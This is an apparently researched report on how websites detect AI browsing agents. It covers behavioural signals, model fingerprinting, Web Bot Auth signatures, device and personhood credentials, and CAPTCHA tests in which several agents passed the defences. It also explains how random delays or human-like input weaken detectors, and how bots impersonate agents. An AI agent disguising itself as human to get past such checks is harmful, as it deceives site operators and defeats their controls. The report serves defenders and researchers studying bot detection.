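Cloudflare has built behavioural measurement into a product for its enterprise customers. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare adds a small script to a site's pages as they pass through its network. The script records pointer movement, keyboard activity, changes of focus (which part of the page is ready for input) and whether the page is visible. It sends these records back at regular intervals, and Cloudflare uses them to adjust the visitor's bot score.

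Precursor evaluates the whole session, so a bot can't reset the evaluation by reloading the page. Cloudflare's older Turnstile system mainly checks visitors at particular moments, such as login or checkout. Elmore and Wolters argue that bots can appear human briefly but struggle to do so throughout a visit. They point out that human pointer movement reflects the wrist's range and a slight hand tremor, whereas automated movement tends to follow straight lines or mathematically perfect curves.

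The system also compares different kinds of evidence, checking, for instance, whether pointer activity fits the time the page was visible and whether key presses occur only when a text field is in focus. People who navigate by keyboard could easily fail the second check because they press Tab and the arrow keys outside text fields. Each signal contributes only part of the score, but Elmore and Wolters don't explain how Cloudflare allows for these visitors.

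To protect privacy, Precursor records the rhythm of typing but not which keys the visitor presses. Cloudflare says it doesn't link the behavioural signals to user accounts or lasting profiles, or show them to the site's owner.

The announcement gives no detection rate or false positive rate, and it reports no tests on named AI agents. Its example of automated behaviour is a mouse automation library that moves the pointer in straight lines at a constant speed. Every agent in FP-Agent skipped pointer movement altogether, which should be at least as easy to notice. The agents that Kang and colleagues saw moving the pointer would be a better test.

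Site owners can let Precursor observe visitors in the background or challenge anyone without a verified session. Starting with observation would let them check its scores for customers they already know to be people, including those who use a keyboard or screen reader, before it interrupts anyone's visit.

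## Judging pauses, choices and context when the input looks human

An agent may run in its user's own browser, type at a human pace and move the pointer along a believable path, but it still has to decide what to do next. A site can record how long each decision took and what the agent chose, and can consider whether the visit makes sense for the person who seems to be making it.

### Pauses while the model works

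An agent does nothing on the page while it waits for its model to reply. If the reply contains several actions, the harness carries them out in quick succession. Choudhary and colleagues therefore expected the gaps between an agent's actions to form two clusters, one under a second (within a burst) and one over a second (between bursts). They expected people's gaps to vary more smoothly and those of conventional scripts to be more uniform.

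They built four measurements to capture the pattern, including the time before the first action and how clearly the gaps fell into two groups. They then removed measurements from their detector one at a time, starting with the one whose loss mattered least. All four were gone by the tenth removal, and the detector still caught every agent.

Pauses therefore added nothing in that test, but the detector had much easier evidence, such as how rarely the agents moved the pointer. The human data also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who had little to read. The result doesn't show how useful pauses would be against an agent whose pointer movements look human.

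Agents also differ in how they pause. In tests by Kang and colleagues, ChatGPT acted in rapid bursts separated by long silences, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds. The researchers think it may have been reasoning at length or waiting for confirmation. If an agent stops to ask its user's permission, its longest pause may be the time the user takes to reply. AutoGen, an open-source framework, had the longest average gaps between actions, probably because it queries its model before each one. Claude acted quickly and Gemini slowly, both at a consistent pace.

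The length of a pause also depends on the task. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million search requests, found a median gap of 14 seconds before a query that explored a new side of a topic and 6 seconds before one that nearly repeated the previous query. A rule that flagged every ten-second pause would therefore partly sort visits by what the visitor was looking for.

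A more capable model doesn't necessarily remove this signal. It may answer faster, or its developer may let it reason for longer.

### Which actions, and in what order

Developers usually judge an agent by whether it finishes its task. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (Tang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with how people shop, which involves exploring, hesitating and comparing. Going back to the same pair of shoes three times is normal for a person but would count as a fault in an agent.

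This suggests that agents should take shorter routes than people, and some do. According to *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), very short routes often result from choosing a prominent option too early. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a test of web agents, Fara took the fewest steps of the small agents and saw the least relevant information of any agent. But OpenAI's agent saw more information than one based on Qwen3.5 while using its steps more efficiently. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents playing shoppers resembled people in their overall action counts, but explored more thoroughly and chose different products.

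A detector that flags only short visits would miss the thorough agents, but flagging thorough visits as well would catch careful shoppers. The detector needs a baseline of how people usually behave on the particular site.

Models that imitate shoppers from a prompt alone can click and add items to the cart far more often than real shoppers do. Tang and colleagues compared several simulators with real sessions from a large Asian marketplace. The real shoppers had a click rate of 9 per cent and an add-to-cart rate of 16 per cent. RecAgent, an earlier simulator that relies on prompting, had rates of 18 and 80 per cent.

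The researchers trained their own simulator, RecVerse, on recorded sessions and rewarded it for matching their overall pattern. Its rates were 8 and 20 per cent, though it bought things much less often than real shoppers did. Human judges who compared its sessions with real ones preferred the real one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for STA, the best earlier simulator that works from screenshots. If judges couldn't tell the difference, they would prefer the real one about 50 per cent of the time.

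A simulator can produce ordinary-looking sessions without predicting an individual's choices. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a later simulator the same pages and history as real shoppers. It chose the same next action as the shopper only 32 per cent of the time, but when it browsed freely, its average session length was within two actions of the real average.

Both studies show that a model can learn a more human pattern of choices from data. Both teams built their simulators to test recommendation systems on reconstructed shop pages, so the results don't describe agents on live websites. The main simulators used a model with only 2 billion parameters, so learning this pattern doesn't require a leading system. The order and number of actions are therefore less durable evidence than something fixed in a harness's code, which doesn't change as the model learns.

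The order of actions may be more useful for separating agents from conventional scripts, because scripts follow fixed sequences, according to *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks With Multiagent LLMs* (2025). For example, if a shop moves its search box, a script may repeat the failed step.

### Whether the visit suits the supposed person

A site can also check whether a visit's language, hour, place and purpose fit the person who appears to be making it. Suppose a plumber in Leeds gets 300 visits to her website overnight. The browsers are set to Portuguese, the connections come from Brazil, and nobody looks at her prices or phone number. Any one visitor could be a Brazilian moving to Leeds, but 300 in one night would be hard to explain.

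Some of these clues come from the machine and browser. Kang and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT never sent the header that lists a user's preferred languages, and AutoGen sent it with only 3 per cent of its requests. Browser Use and Skyvern always sent it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Manus reported its time zone as UTC, which is common on servers but unusual on home computers. A better model wouldn't change either detail, but running the agent in the user's everyday browser would, because that browser is already set to the user's language and time zone.

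Other clues come from the agent's decisions. An agent models human context when it uses what it knows about its user, such as her town, budget and diary, to make choices that fit together. If a woman in Leeds asks for a plumber for Saturday, a good agent looks for local firms and checks their weekend charges, while a poor one might contact a firm in London or choose one that doesn't work on Saturdays.

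Developers want agents to make choices that suit their users because this makes the agents more useful. As models improve, agents will get better at this even if nobody is trying to disguise them, so purpose and place will become weaker evidence of automation.

The time of a visit is weak evidence for identifying many agents, because they start work when their users ask. A scheduled task is easier to notice, such as checking the same price at exactly 3 a.m. every night. The studies by Kang's and Wang's teams can't show how well timing identifies agents, because the researchers decided when their agents ran.

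Many real people also browse in unusual contexts. A nurse who works nights may shop at 4 a.m. in a language that few of her neighbours speak, and send the order to a relative abroad. A detector that treated each of these details as separate evidence of a bot could flag her for ordinary facts of her life.

Even when the context of a visit perfectly matches a real customer, the visitor may be an agent. If a woman in Leeds asks an assistant to find a plumber, its visit has the right language, hour, place and purpose because they are hers. Context can reveal that a visit has no plausible customer behind it, which helps against purchased traffic, but it can't distinguish a customer from an agent acting for her.

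As with typing and pointer evidence, combining weak clues of this kind would generally count as detecting sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT).

### Naming the model behind an agent

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a website can identify the language model driving an agent. They gave 14 models 1,050 tasks each. In two sets of tasks, the agents had to answer factual questions from Wikipedia, and in two others they had to find products on Amazon. Every model used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots.

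A script recorded the agents' clicks, key presses, scrolls and page changes. The researchers calculated 41 measurements from each visit, including the average time between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled, and how often it used the back button. They trained several classifiers to identify the agent's model from these measurements. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, performed best.

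The average F1 score across the 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks. Random guessing would score about 0.07. The abstract's figure of "up to 96%" is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The lowest score was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets.

On the Wikipedia questions analysed in detail, timing mattered most, especially how much the gaps between clicks varied, the average gap, and the time before the first action. The models' speed could partly reflect the software serving them, so the researchers ran three models on two serving systems. A classifier trained on data from one system still scored 0.83 or 0.84 on data from the other.

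Random delays between actions sharply reduced the classifier's scores, but retraining it on delayed visits recovered most of the loss. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they pressed keys like Enter and Tab. In a test with four models, giving them all the same browsing procedure also cut the F1 score, from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining raised it to 0.955.

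Changing the harness hurt identification more. Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran six of the models in Browser Use, on one set of Wikipedia questions and one set of shopping tasks. Random guessing among six models would score about 0.17.

| Harness in training | Harness in the test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | The same one | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| One | The other one | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Both | Either one | 0.74 to 0.81 |

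The harness determines which actions are available and the model determines how to use them, so the classifier had learned the behaviour of particular combinations of harness and model. It needed examples from both harnesses to recognise the models in either one.

Performance also depended on the site and the task. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored only 0.41 or 0.50 on the other, and one trained on both sets scored 0.30 on Amazon. A website would have to collect examples from its own pages and replace them as models and harnesses changed.

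Across all 14 models, the researchers found no significant relationship between a model's accuracy and how easily the classifier could name it. The classifier did, however, recognise UI-TARS, which answered 3 per cent of one set of questions correctly, more easily than Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 88 per cent correctly (F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.69).

They also tested whether a classifier could detect a model that wasn't in its training data, measuring this by the area under the ROC curve. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the detector's threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen visit of the kind the detector is meant to find scores higher than a randomly chosen visit of the other kind. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

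Most of the unseen models had areas above 0.60, which is a modest result. The highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, usually the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it, fell below 0.5 on three of the four sets, meaning the classifier tended to score its visits there as more familiar than those of models it had trained on.

None of these scores measures how well a detector separates agents from people. The study had no human visitors, and it assumes the site has already established by some other method that a visitor is automated. The main classifier would have labeled a person's visit as one of the 14 models. An advertising auditor also has little need for the model's name, since the rules on invalid traffic don't depend on it.

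### Agents and people on the same pages

Kang and colleagues did include people in their study. Their seven-page website presented five kinds of situation designed to reveal how a visitor reads and reacts to a page. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. A quiz had hidden labels that disagreed with the visible answers. Another page waited between 1.5 and 3 seconds before confirming a click.

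Each of the six agents went through the site 30 times, with instructions to do one short, natural thing on each page and move on. Thirty people did the same once each, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each. Some differences came from how the agents read pages. For example, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that was hidden until the pointer reached it.

The researchers first gave their classifier only the timing of requests to the server, including how long visitors stayed on a page. It was much better at distinguishing programs from each other than at picking out people. The average F1 score was 0.852, but the score for people was 0.542, the lowest for any kind of visitor. This is probably because the 30 people each read and reacted at their own speed, while an agent's 30 runs all came from the same program.

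Timing was also slow to become useful, scoring around 0.3 on the first few requests and remaining weak through the first 30. All the evidence together scored above 0.60 after three requests, mainly because the headers and encrypted connection were available immediately.

The classifier's perfect score from behaviour on the page doesn't show that pauses and choices would be enough. The 108 behavioural measurements included keystrokes and pointer movements, which already separate many agents from people. They also included which pages each visitor had opened. Four of the agents always skipped the last page, while the human participants were told to complete all seven. That difference alone could have separated those four agents from the people, but an ordinary website doesn't give its visitors a list of pages to complete.

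The researchers also asked people not to return to pages they had already visited, to match the agents' instructions. This made the comparison fairer but removed some of the wandering and checking that people normally do. To measure how well decisions alone distinguish agents from people, a study would need both groups to have similar input and browse freely, and a classifier that used only their pauses and choices.

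### The limit on any detector

A given set of measurements limits what even the best classifier can learn. This limit is easiest to state for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of agents that the detector catches and the share of people that it correctly passes. Flagging visitors by tossing a coin gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average.

In an invented example, a site records only whether a visitor's pause is short, medium or long.

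| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Agents | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The best the site can do is flag the long pauses. This catches 50 per cent of agents and correctly passes 80 per cent of people, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Flagging medium pauses too would catch another 30 per cent of the agents but also wrongly flag another 30 per cent of the people, so balanced accuracy would stay the same.

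For any detector,

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(flag | agent) + 1 − P(flag | person)]

= ½ + ½ × [P(flag | agent) − P(flag | person)].

The difference in the last bracket depends on which results the detector flags. Its largest possible value is the total variation distance (TV) between agents' behaviour and people's, so the best possible balanced accuracy is ½ + TV/2. In the example, the long pauses give a TV of 0.3, so the best balanced accuracy is again 0.65.

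If agents produced each result as often as people do, the total variation distance (TV) between them would be zero and no classifier could do better than chance. A site can raise the limit on balanced accuracy only by measuring something else or observing for longer. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare agents are.

### Why longer visits help

Small differences in each action can add up over a long visit. Suppose a site takes one measurement per action, such as the length of the pause before it on a suitable scale. Suppose also that the measurements are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for people and agents, but that the agents' average is 0.2 standard deviations higher.

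The best detector adds up the measurements. After *n* actions, the difference between the average totals has grown *n* times, but the random variation in a total has grown only by a factor of √*n*. The two groups are therefore

*d* = 0.2 × √*n*

standard deviations apart. The area under the ROC curve is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The best balanced accuracy is Φ(*d*/2).

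| Actions | *d* | Area under the ROC curve | Best balanced accuracy | Agents caught if 1% of people are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 2% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 4% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 37% |

One action gives almost no indication of whether a visitor is a person or an agent, but a hundred are informative. As the last column shows, even with an area under the curve of 0.92, a site that will tolerate wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of people would still miss most of the agents.

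If agents improve enough that the difference per action falls from 0.2 to 0.1 standard deviations, the site needs 400 actions instead of 100 to reach the same result.

### Real visits are harder

Most visits are much shorter than 100 actions. Zhao and colleagues' shopping data contains 577,670 actions in 64,729 sessions, or about nine per session. In the example, nine actions give an area of 0.66. Lugoloobi and colleagues had the same difficulty when identifying models. Their average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

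A site could join several visits. Zhao and colleagues linked the sessions of 5,768 shoppers, who averaged about 86 actions over ten visits. In the example, 86 actions give an area of about 0.9. But this works only if the same kind of visitor made all ten visits. If a woman does some of her shopping herself and leaves the rest to an assistant, her account's history mixes her actions with the assistant's.

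Real actions also depend on each other. A visitor who pauses for a long time over one product may be comparing it with the next, and will probably pause there too. If every pair of measurements in a visit has a correlation of *r*, then *n* actions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred actions are worth about nine, and the area under the curve falls from 0.92 to 0.67. Even an endless visit would be worth no more than ten independent actions.

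A detector can sometimes use the way behavior depends on context. If people pause longer on long pages and an agent doesn't, that difference is evidence even if their average pauses are the same.

Differences between people cause the same loss as correlation does. A slow reader is slow on every page, so watching her for longer gives the site a better estimate of her reading speed but doesn't show why she reads at that speed. A site with customer accounts could compare her with her own past visits.

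The example also assumes that agents differ from people in the way the detector was trained to recognize. Suppose it was trained on agents that pause longer than people, but a new agent's pauses are shorter than people's by the same amount. After 100 actions, the area under the curve would be 0.08, meaning the detector would rate a person as more suspicious than the agent about 92% of the time. A detector could avoid this by flagging anyone unusually fast or slow, but then it would also flag people who skim and people who need longer to read.

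## Verifying identity by signature, device proof or challenge

A site can ask visitors for proof of what they are instead of inferring it. The methods in use or in development prove different things, and none of them quite proves that a person is using the page.

| What the site asks for | What a good answer establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's signature | Which service sent the request | Who asked for it, and why |
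| Device attestation | The device is genuine | Whether a person or a program is using it |
| A personhood credential | A real person obtained it | Whether that person is present |
| Proof-of-work | A computer did a calculation | Who or what controls the computer |
| A CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | Whether the solver was a person |

### Visitors that borrow an agent's name

Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that carried the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The visitors were credential stuffing, or trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The figures come from Cequence, a security company that sells bot management. Across five industries that week, Cequence counted only about two-thirds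 as many visits from genuine agents as that.

Any program can put any name in its User-Agent header, so it can easily impersonate a well-known agent. This helps when a site treats well-known agents more leniently than unknown ones. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for login details. Ahmed's *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (2026) adds that the actor used the names of OpenAI's and Claude's crawlers, among others, and also looked for private keys and cloud configuration files.

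Pogorelec describes automated visits to a large telecom carrier's sites that appeared to come from ordinary desktop browsers. This new kind of traffic began a day after a big consumer platform released a personal agent in September. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

A browser update exposed the automated traffic at the carrier. Customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic went from almost none to about 98 per cent in 48 hours, as would happen if one operator updated all its cloud browsers together. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious. A site that relied on self-reported names would have mistaken the marketplace's attackers for an agent and the carrier's agent for customers.

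### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a site check which service sent a request instead of taking the sender's word for it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). It uses a pair of keys, which are large numbers that a computer generates together. The private key makes signatures. The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so its owner can safely publish it.

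Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure. If the operator of a shopping agent owns the domain shopper.example, it works like this:

1. The operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on shopper.example.
2. When the agent requests a page from a shop, its software signs parts of the request with the private key. These include at least the shop's domain name and the address that leads to the public key. The signature also covers the time of signing, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key.
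3. The shop reads the address in the request, fetches the public key or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed parts or used a different private key.

If the check succeeds, the shop can log the address of the key file and allow, limit or block that operator's requests, much as it would for an IP address. The signature works wherever the agent's computer is. Published lists of cloud IP addresses can be confusing, because a cloud company and an agent provider that rents its machine may both list the same address. A provider can also replace its keys without losing its identity, because sites identify it by the address where it publishes them.

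Someone who copied a signature that covers only the shop's domain name could reuse it on any page of the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and suggest that operators also sign details such as the page's path. OpenAI does this. Castle, which sells bot detection, published the headers of a request from OpenAI's agent, and the signature covered the path and the type of request as well as the domain.

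The protocol has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The operator can delete the public key from its file, but each site keeps accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its stored copy of the file. With Meunier and Major's example file, that could take a day.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there, so a fraudster could sign every request correctly. A site needs some other reason to trust the domain, which is easy to find for a familiar domain such as chatgpt.com but hard to find for one that appeared last week.

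A site that trusts the operator still may not know what the operator's customer is doing. Castle points out that a signed request from OpenAI's agent could come from someone automating a checkout or from someone guessing passwords. Both requests would carry the same identity, because OpenAI signs for all its customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide their users from servers.

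Signing with a separate key for each customer would solve this, but Meunier and Major warn that sites could use such keys to track people. Without some way to tell customers apart, a shop that wants to stop one abusive customer may have to block the whole agent. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports a partial solution, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code that a computer can easily make from data but can't easily turn back into that data, so in principle the site can recognise the account without learning whose it is.

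For advertising measurement, a signature only helps a firm place a visit among the declared agents it already filters as general invalid traffic (GIVT).

### Adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth isn't yet a finished standard, though it builds on a general method for signing web requests that is. The document history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the proposal as its own draft on 1 September 2026. That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it first.

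Some companies have already adopted the protocol. Castle tested four agents, apparently in mid-2025 judging by the browser versions, and found that only OpenAI's signed its requests. The other three, Browserbase, Skyvern and Comet, didn't identify themselves in any way. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October 2026. Meta didn't announce this, and by the end of the month few of Muse's requests carried a signature.

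*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the best available figure for overall adoption. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found that 97.7 per cent of the legitimate agent sessions it saw on banking, gaming, technology and travel sites between July and September 2026 carried no verified identity. The true share would be higher if Arkose missed some agents, and lower if it mistook some people for agents. The period also ended before Meta began signing.

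Local agents may be slow to adopt the protocol because a private key is hard to keep secret on a customer's laptop. A cloud agent's key can stay on its provider's servers, but if the provider put the key in a program on every customer's laptop, any customer could copy it and sign requests in the provider's name. The provider could instead sign each request on its own server, but this would add a delay and require the laptop to send the server the address of each page before visiting it.

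### Why a missing signature proves nothing

Neither people's browsers nor most agents sign requests under Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major therefore say that a site's operator learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request.

Arkose's figure makes it possible to check how nearly true this is. Suppose that one visit in ten to a site comes from an agent and that 97.7 per cent of agents' visits are unsigned, along with all of people's. The probability that an unsigned visit comes from an agent is then

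0.1 × 0.977 / (0.1 × 0.977 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.098.

The missing signature lowered the probability that the visitor is an agent from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent. If half of all agents' visits carried signatures, a missing one would lower it to about 5 per cent. That would be more useful for estimating totals but still wouldn't identify any particular visitor.

The lack of a signature does not suggest bad intentions. Arkose classed Muse as a "non-disclosing good agent" because it looked like Chrome but had no sessions linked to an attack. Another agent, Instinct, used techniques common among attackers, so 96.8 per cent of its sessions appeared to carry medium or high risk, but Arkose found no attacks linked to it either.

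If an operator signs all of its agent's requests, a site can refuse that agent's privileges to any visitor that uses the agent's name without a signature. If the agent at the October marketplace had signed all its requests, the site could have rejected all 414,210 false ones this way. The test doesn't yet work for an operator that signs only some requests, as Meta does, because an unsigned visitor that claims to be Muse may really be Muse.

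If a provider's server goes down, sites that need its key can't fetch it, and requests from all the provider's agents may go unverified at once. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep using any stored copy of the key and not to treat the failure as evidence against the agent.

### Proving that a device is genuine

Device attestation is proof from a device's hardware or maker about what the device is. Apple introduced a version for websites, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. When a site asks for a token, the visitor's iPhone or Mac first proves to Apple that it is genuine, using a key in its security chip. Apple also checks that the user's account is in good standing. Another company, called the issuer, then signs a token, and the browser passes it to the site. The user doesn't have to click or solve anything.

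Under this design, Apple knows which device asked for a token but not which site requested it, and the site learns that the token is valid but not which device it came from. To stop the issuer from linking the device to the site, the device disguises the token before the issuer signs it, a technique called a blind signature.

In the common RSA version, the issuer has a public key made of two numbers, *N* and *e*, and a private key *d*. The device multiplies its token *m* by *r*ᵉ, where *r* is a random number it keeps secret. The issuer raises the result to the power *d*, and the keys are chosen so that

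(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r* (mod *N*),

where "mod *N*" means that only the remainder after division by *N* counts. The device then divides by *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on the original token.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the method also works with small numbers. Let *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, let the token be 4 and let the random number be 2. The device sends 4 × 2³ = 32. The issuer calculates 32⁷ mod 33, which is 32 again, and sends it back. The device divides by 2 and gets 16. The site checks that 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, which matches the token. The issuer saw only the number 32, so it couldn't recognise the 4 or the 16 if the site later showed them to it.

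A token is useful for detecting a program that falsely claims to be an iPhone, as many of the bots did in the traffic that Venugopalan and colleagues bought. It is much less useful for detecting a local agent. If an assistant works in the browser on its user's own Mac, the Mac is genuine and the user's account is in good standing, so the browser can supply a token whether the user or the assistant clicked. Apple could attest to more of the software on the machine, but an assistant that the user chose to install is also legitimate software.

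Click farms also pass this check, because they use real phones. A visitor without a token may just have a different device or browser. Apple built its tokens into Safari and its own networking software, but many people use Chromium browsers, as did the local agents in Wang and colleagues' tests.

In 2023 Google proposed a broader system, Web Environment Integrity, that would have let sites request proof about a visitor's browser and device. Mozilla and other critics objected that sites could use it to exclude unusual browsers and operating systems, and Google dropped the plan that November. Requiring such proof gives device and browser makers a good deal of control over who can use the web.

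### Proving that a person exists

A personhood credential would let someone prove to a site that she is a real person without revealing who she is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper. An issuer, such as a government office, would check people in the physical world and give each of them at most one credential. The system would also have to prevent sites and issuers from using the credential to track a person across the web.

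One way to meet both requirements is to store a secret number *s* on the person's phone. For each site, the phone calculates a pseudonym

*P* = H(*s*, site name),

where H is a hash function. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that *s* belongs to a credential the issuer really granted, without revealing *s*. A ticket seller would see the same pseudonym every time she came back, so it could hold her to four tickets. A forum would see a different pseudonym and couldn't connect it with the first.

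The scheme relies on AI agents being unable to attend an appointment in a human body or forge the issuer's signature, however well they browse. But people can lend or sell their credentials. The limit of one credential per person doesn't prevent this, but it makes large-scale fraud expensive, because 10,000 false customers would require the credentials of 10,000 real people.

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs one of the best-known attempts. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't already registered.

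### Sending an agent with a credential

A person could also let her agent present the credential for her. The ticket seller would then know that a person was behind the visit, and its four-ticket limit would cover her purchases and her agent's combined. That may be enough for many sites. A ticket seller, for example, mostly wants to stop touts from buying hundreds of seats, and cares little whether a person or an agent buys the tickets.

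A credential is less useful for telling whether a person is looking at the page if people can delegate its use to agents. If an agent presents the credential in the same way as its owner, the site can't distinguish them. A system could require agents to add a label saying that they are acting for someone, but an agent could still present the credential without the label.

A related scheme in development, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), is different from Apple's Private Access Tokens. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would develop PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify and submit it for standardisation. A site with an established relationship to a user would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could then present to other sites (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). The companies hope this will reduce the need for CAPTCHAs,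 forced logins and tracking cookies.

Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* says that an agent could present the tokens too. A shop might issue a token to a woman it knows from years of purchases, and her assistant could use it to book a table at a restaurant whose site she has never visited. The restaurant would learn that some other site vouches for the visitor. This is weaker than proof of personhood, because a purchase history isn't a check of somebody's body or passport, and one person may have accounts at a dozen shops. PACT also has a different stated aim, which is to help both people and bots show that their traffic isn't malicious.

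### Objections about privacy and exclusion

To prevent anyone from getting two credentials, an issuer has to collect something unique about each person, such as an identity document or a biometric scan. If someone steals a database of iris scans, the people in it can't change their irises. In 2023 Kenya suspended registrations for World, which issues credentials based on iris scans, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in Spain.

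The mathematics protects only the credential. A site that sees a new pseudonym can still recognise the visitor from her browser fingerprint, her IP address or the delivery address she types in. If credentials became routine, sites might also ask for them where nobody currently has to prove anything, such as before showing a news article.

Exclusion may be the harder problem. Some people have no identity documents or suitable phone, and some don't want to give a company their biometrics. A site might get a million visits a day from people and 10,000 from undeclared agents. If 97 per cent of the people's visits come with a credential and none of the agents' do, blocking every visit without one would stop 10,000 visits by agents and 30,000 by people. The site would often turn away the same people each day, many of them poor, old or stateless.

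These systems can also concentrate power. Issuers decide who counts as a person, and each site can accept credentials from only a limited number of them. PACT spreads vouching among many sites, but *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) describes it as a protocol for trust in AI agents "on Cloudflare's network". A small website might have little practical choice about whose tokens to trust.

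### CAPTCHAs and proof-of-work

A challenge is a task that a visitor must complete on the spot, with no prior arrangement with the site. In a proof-of-work challenge, the visitor's computer has to solve a problem that takes many attempts. Anubis, an open-source system, uses the hash function SHA-256. A challenge might require the computer to find a number whose hash begins with four zeros. Each character of the hash has 16 possible values, so this takes about 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average, while the site can check the answer by computing one hash.

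Proof-of-work is meant to deter crawling by making the visitor's computer solve a puzzle for each page. If each puzzle takes a second, a person barely notices, but a crawler that fetches a million pages needs nearly 12 days of processor time. The puzzle adds little to an AI agent's workload, because running a language model for each step already takes far more computing.

A CAPTCHA is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. Early ones showed distorted letters, and later ones asked people to pick out images or tick a box. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile mostly assess visitors in the background from their browsers and behaviour, so they work more like bot detectors than puzzles. Even a puzzle that only people could solve wouldn't prove that the visitor was a person, since CAPTCHA farms pay workers to solve puzzles for bots.

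Fayolle and colleagues tested these defences in early 2026 by checking which visitors could reach a page and submit its form. The table counts those that got through. An agent set-up is a particular combination of agent, model, mode and place to run, so the same agent may appear several times.

| Defence | HTTP scrapers (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | Agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
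| Anubis (proof-of-work) | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo (CAPTCHA) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers, who served as the human visitors, passed everything. Two of the six agents also passed everything, including both combinations of defences that the team built. Combining defences stopped most of the other automated visitors, but Fayolle and colleagues warn that a series of CAPTCHAs could make a site much harder for people to use.

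Proof-of-work worked as intended against simple scrapers but had no effect on agents. Turnstile stopped every scripted browser but only two agent set-ups, which suggests that being able to respond to an unexpected page helps a visitor get through. The choice of model also mattered. One of the two agents that passed everything did so with one model but failed the Prosopo CAPTCHA with another. Most of the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better.

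ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests, was one of the agents that Turnstile stopped. Turnstile left it waiting at the verification page without ever refusing it outright. Signing requests helps an agent only if the site's defences check the signature and the owner has decided to let that agent in.

### Which proofs survive better agents

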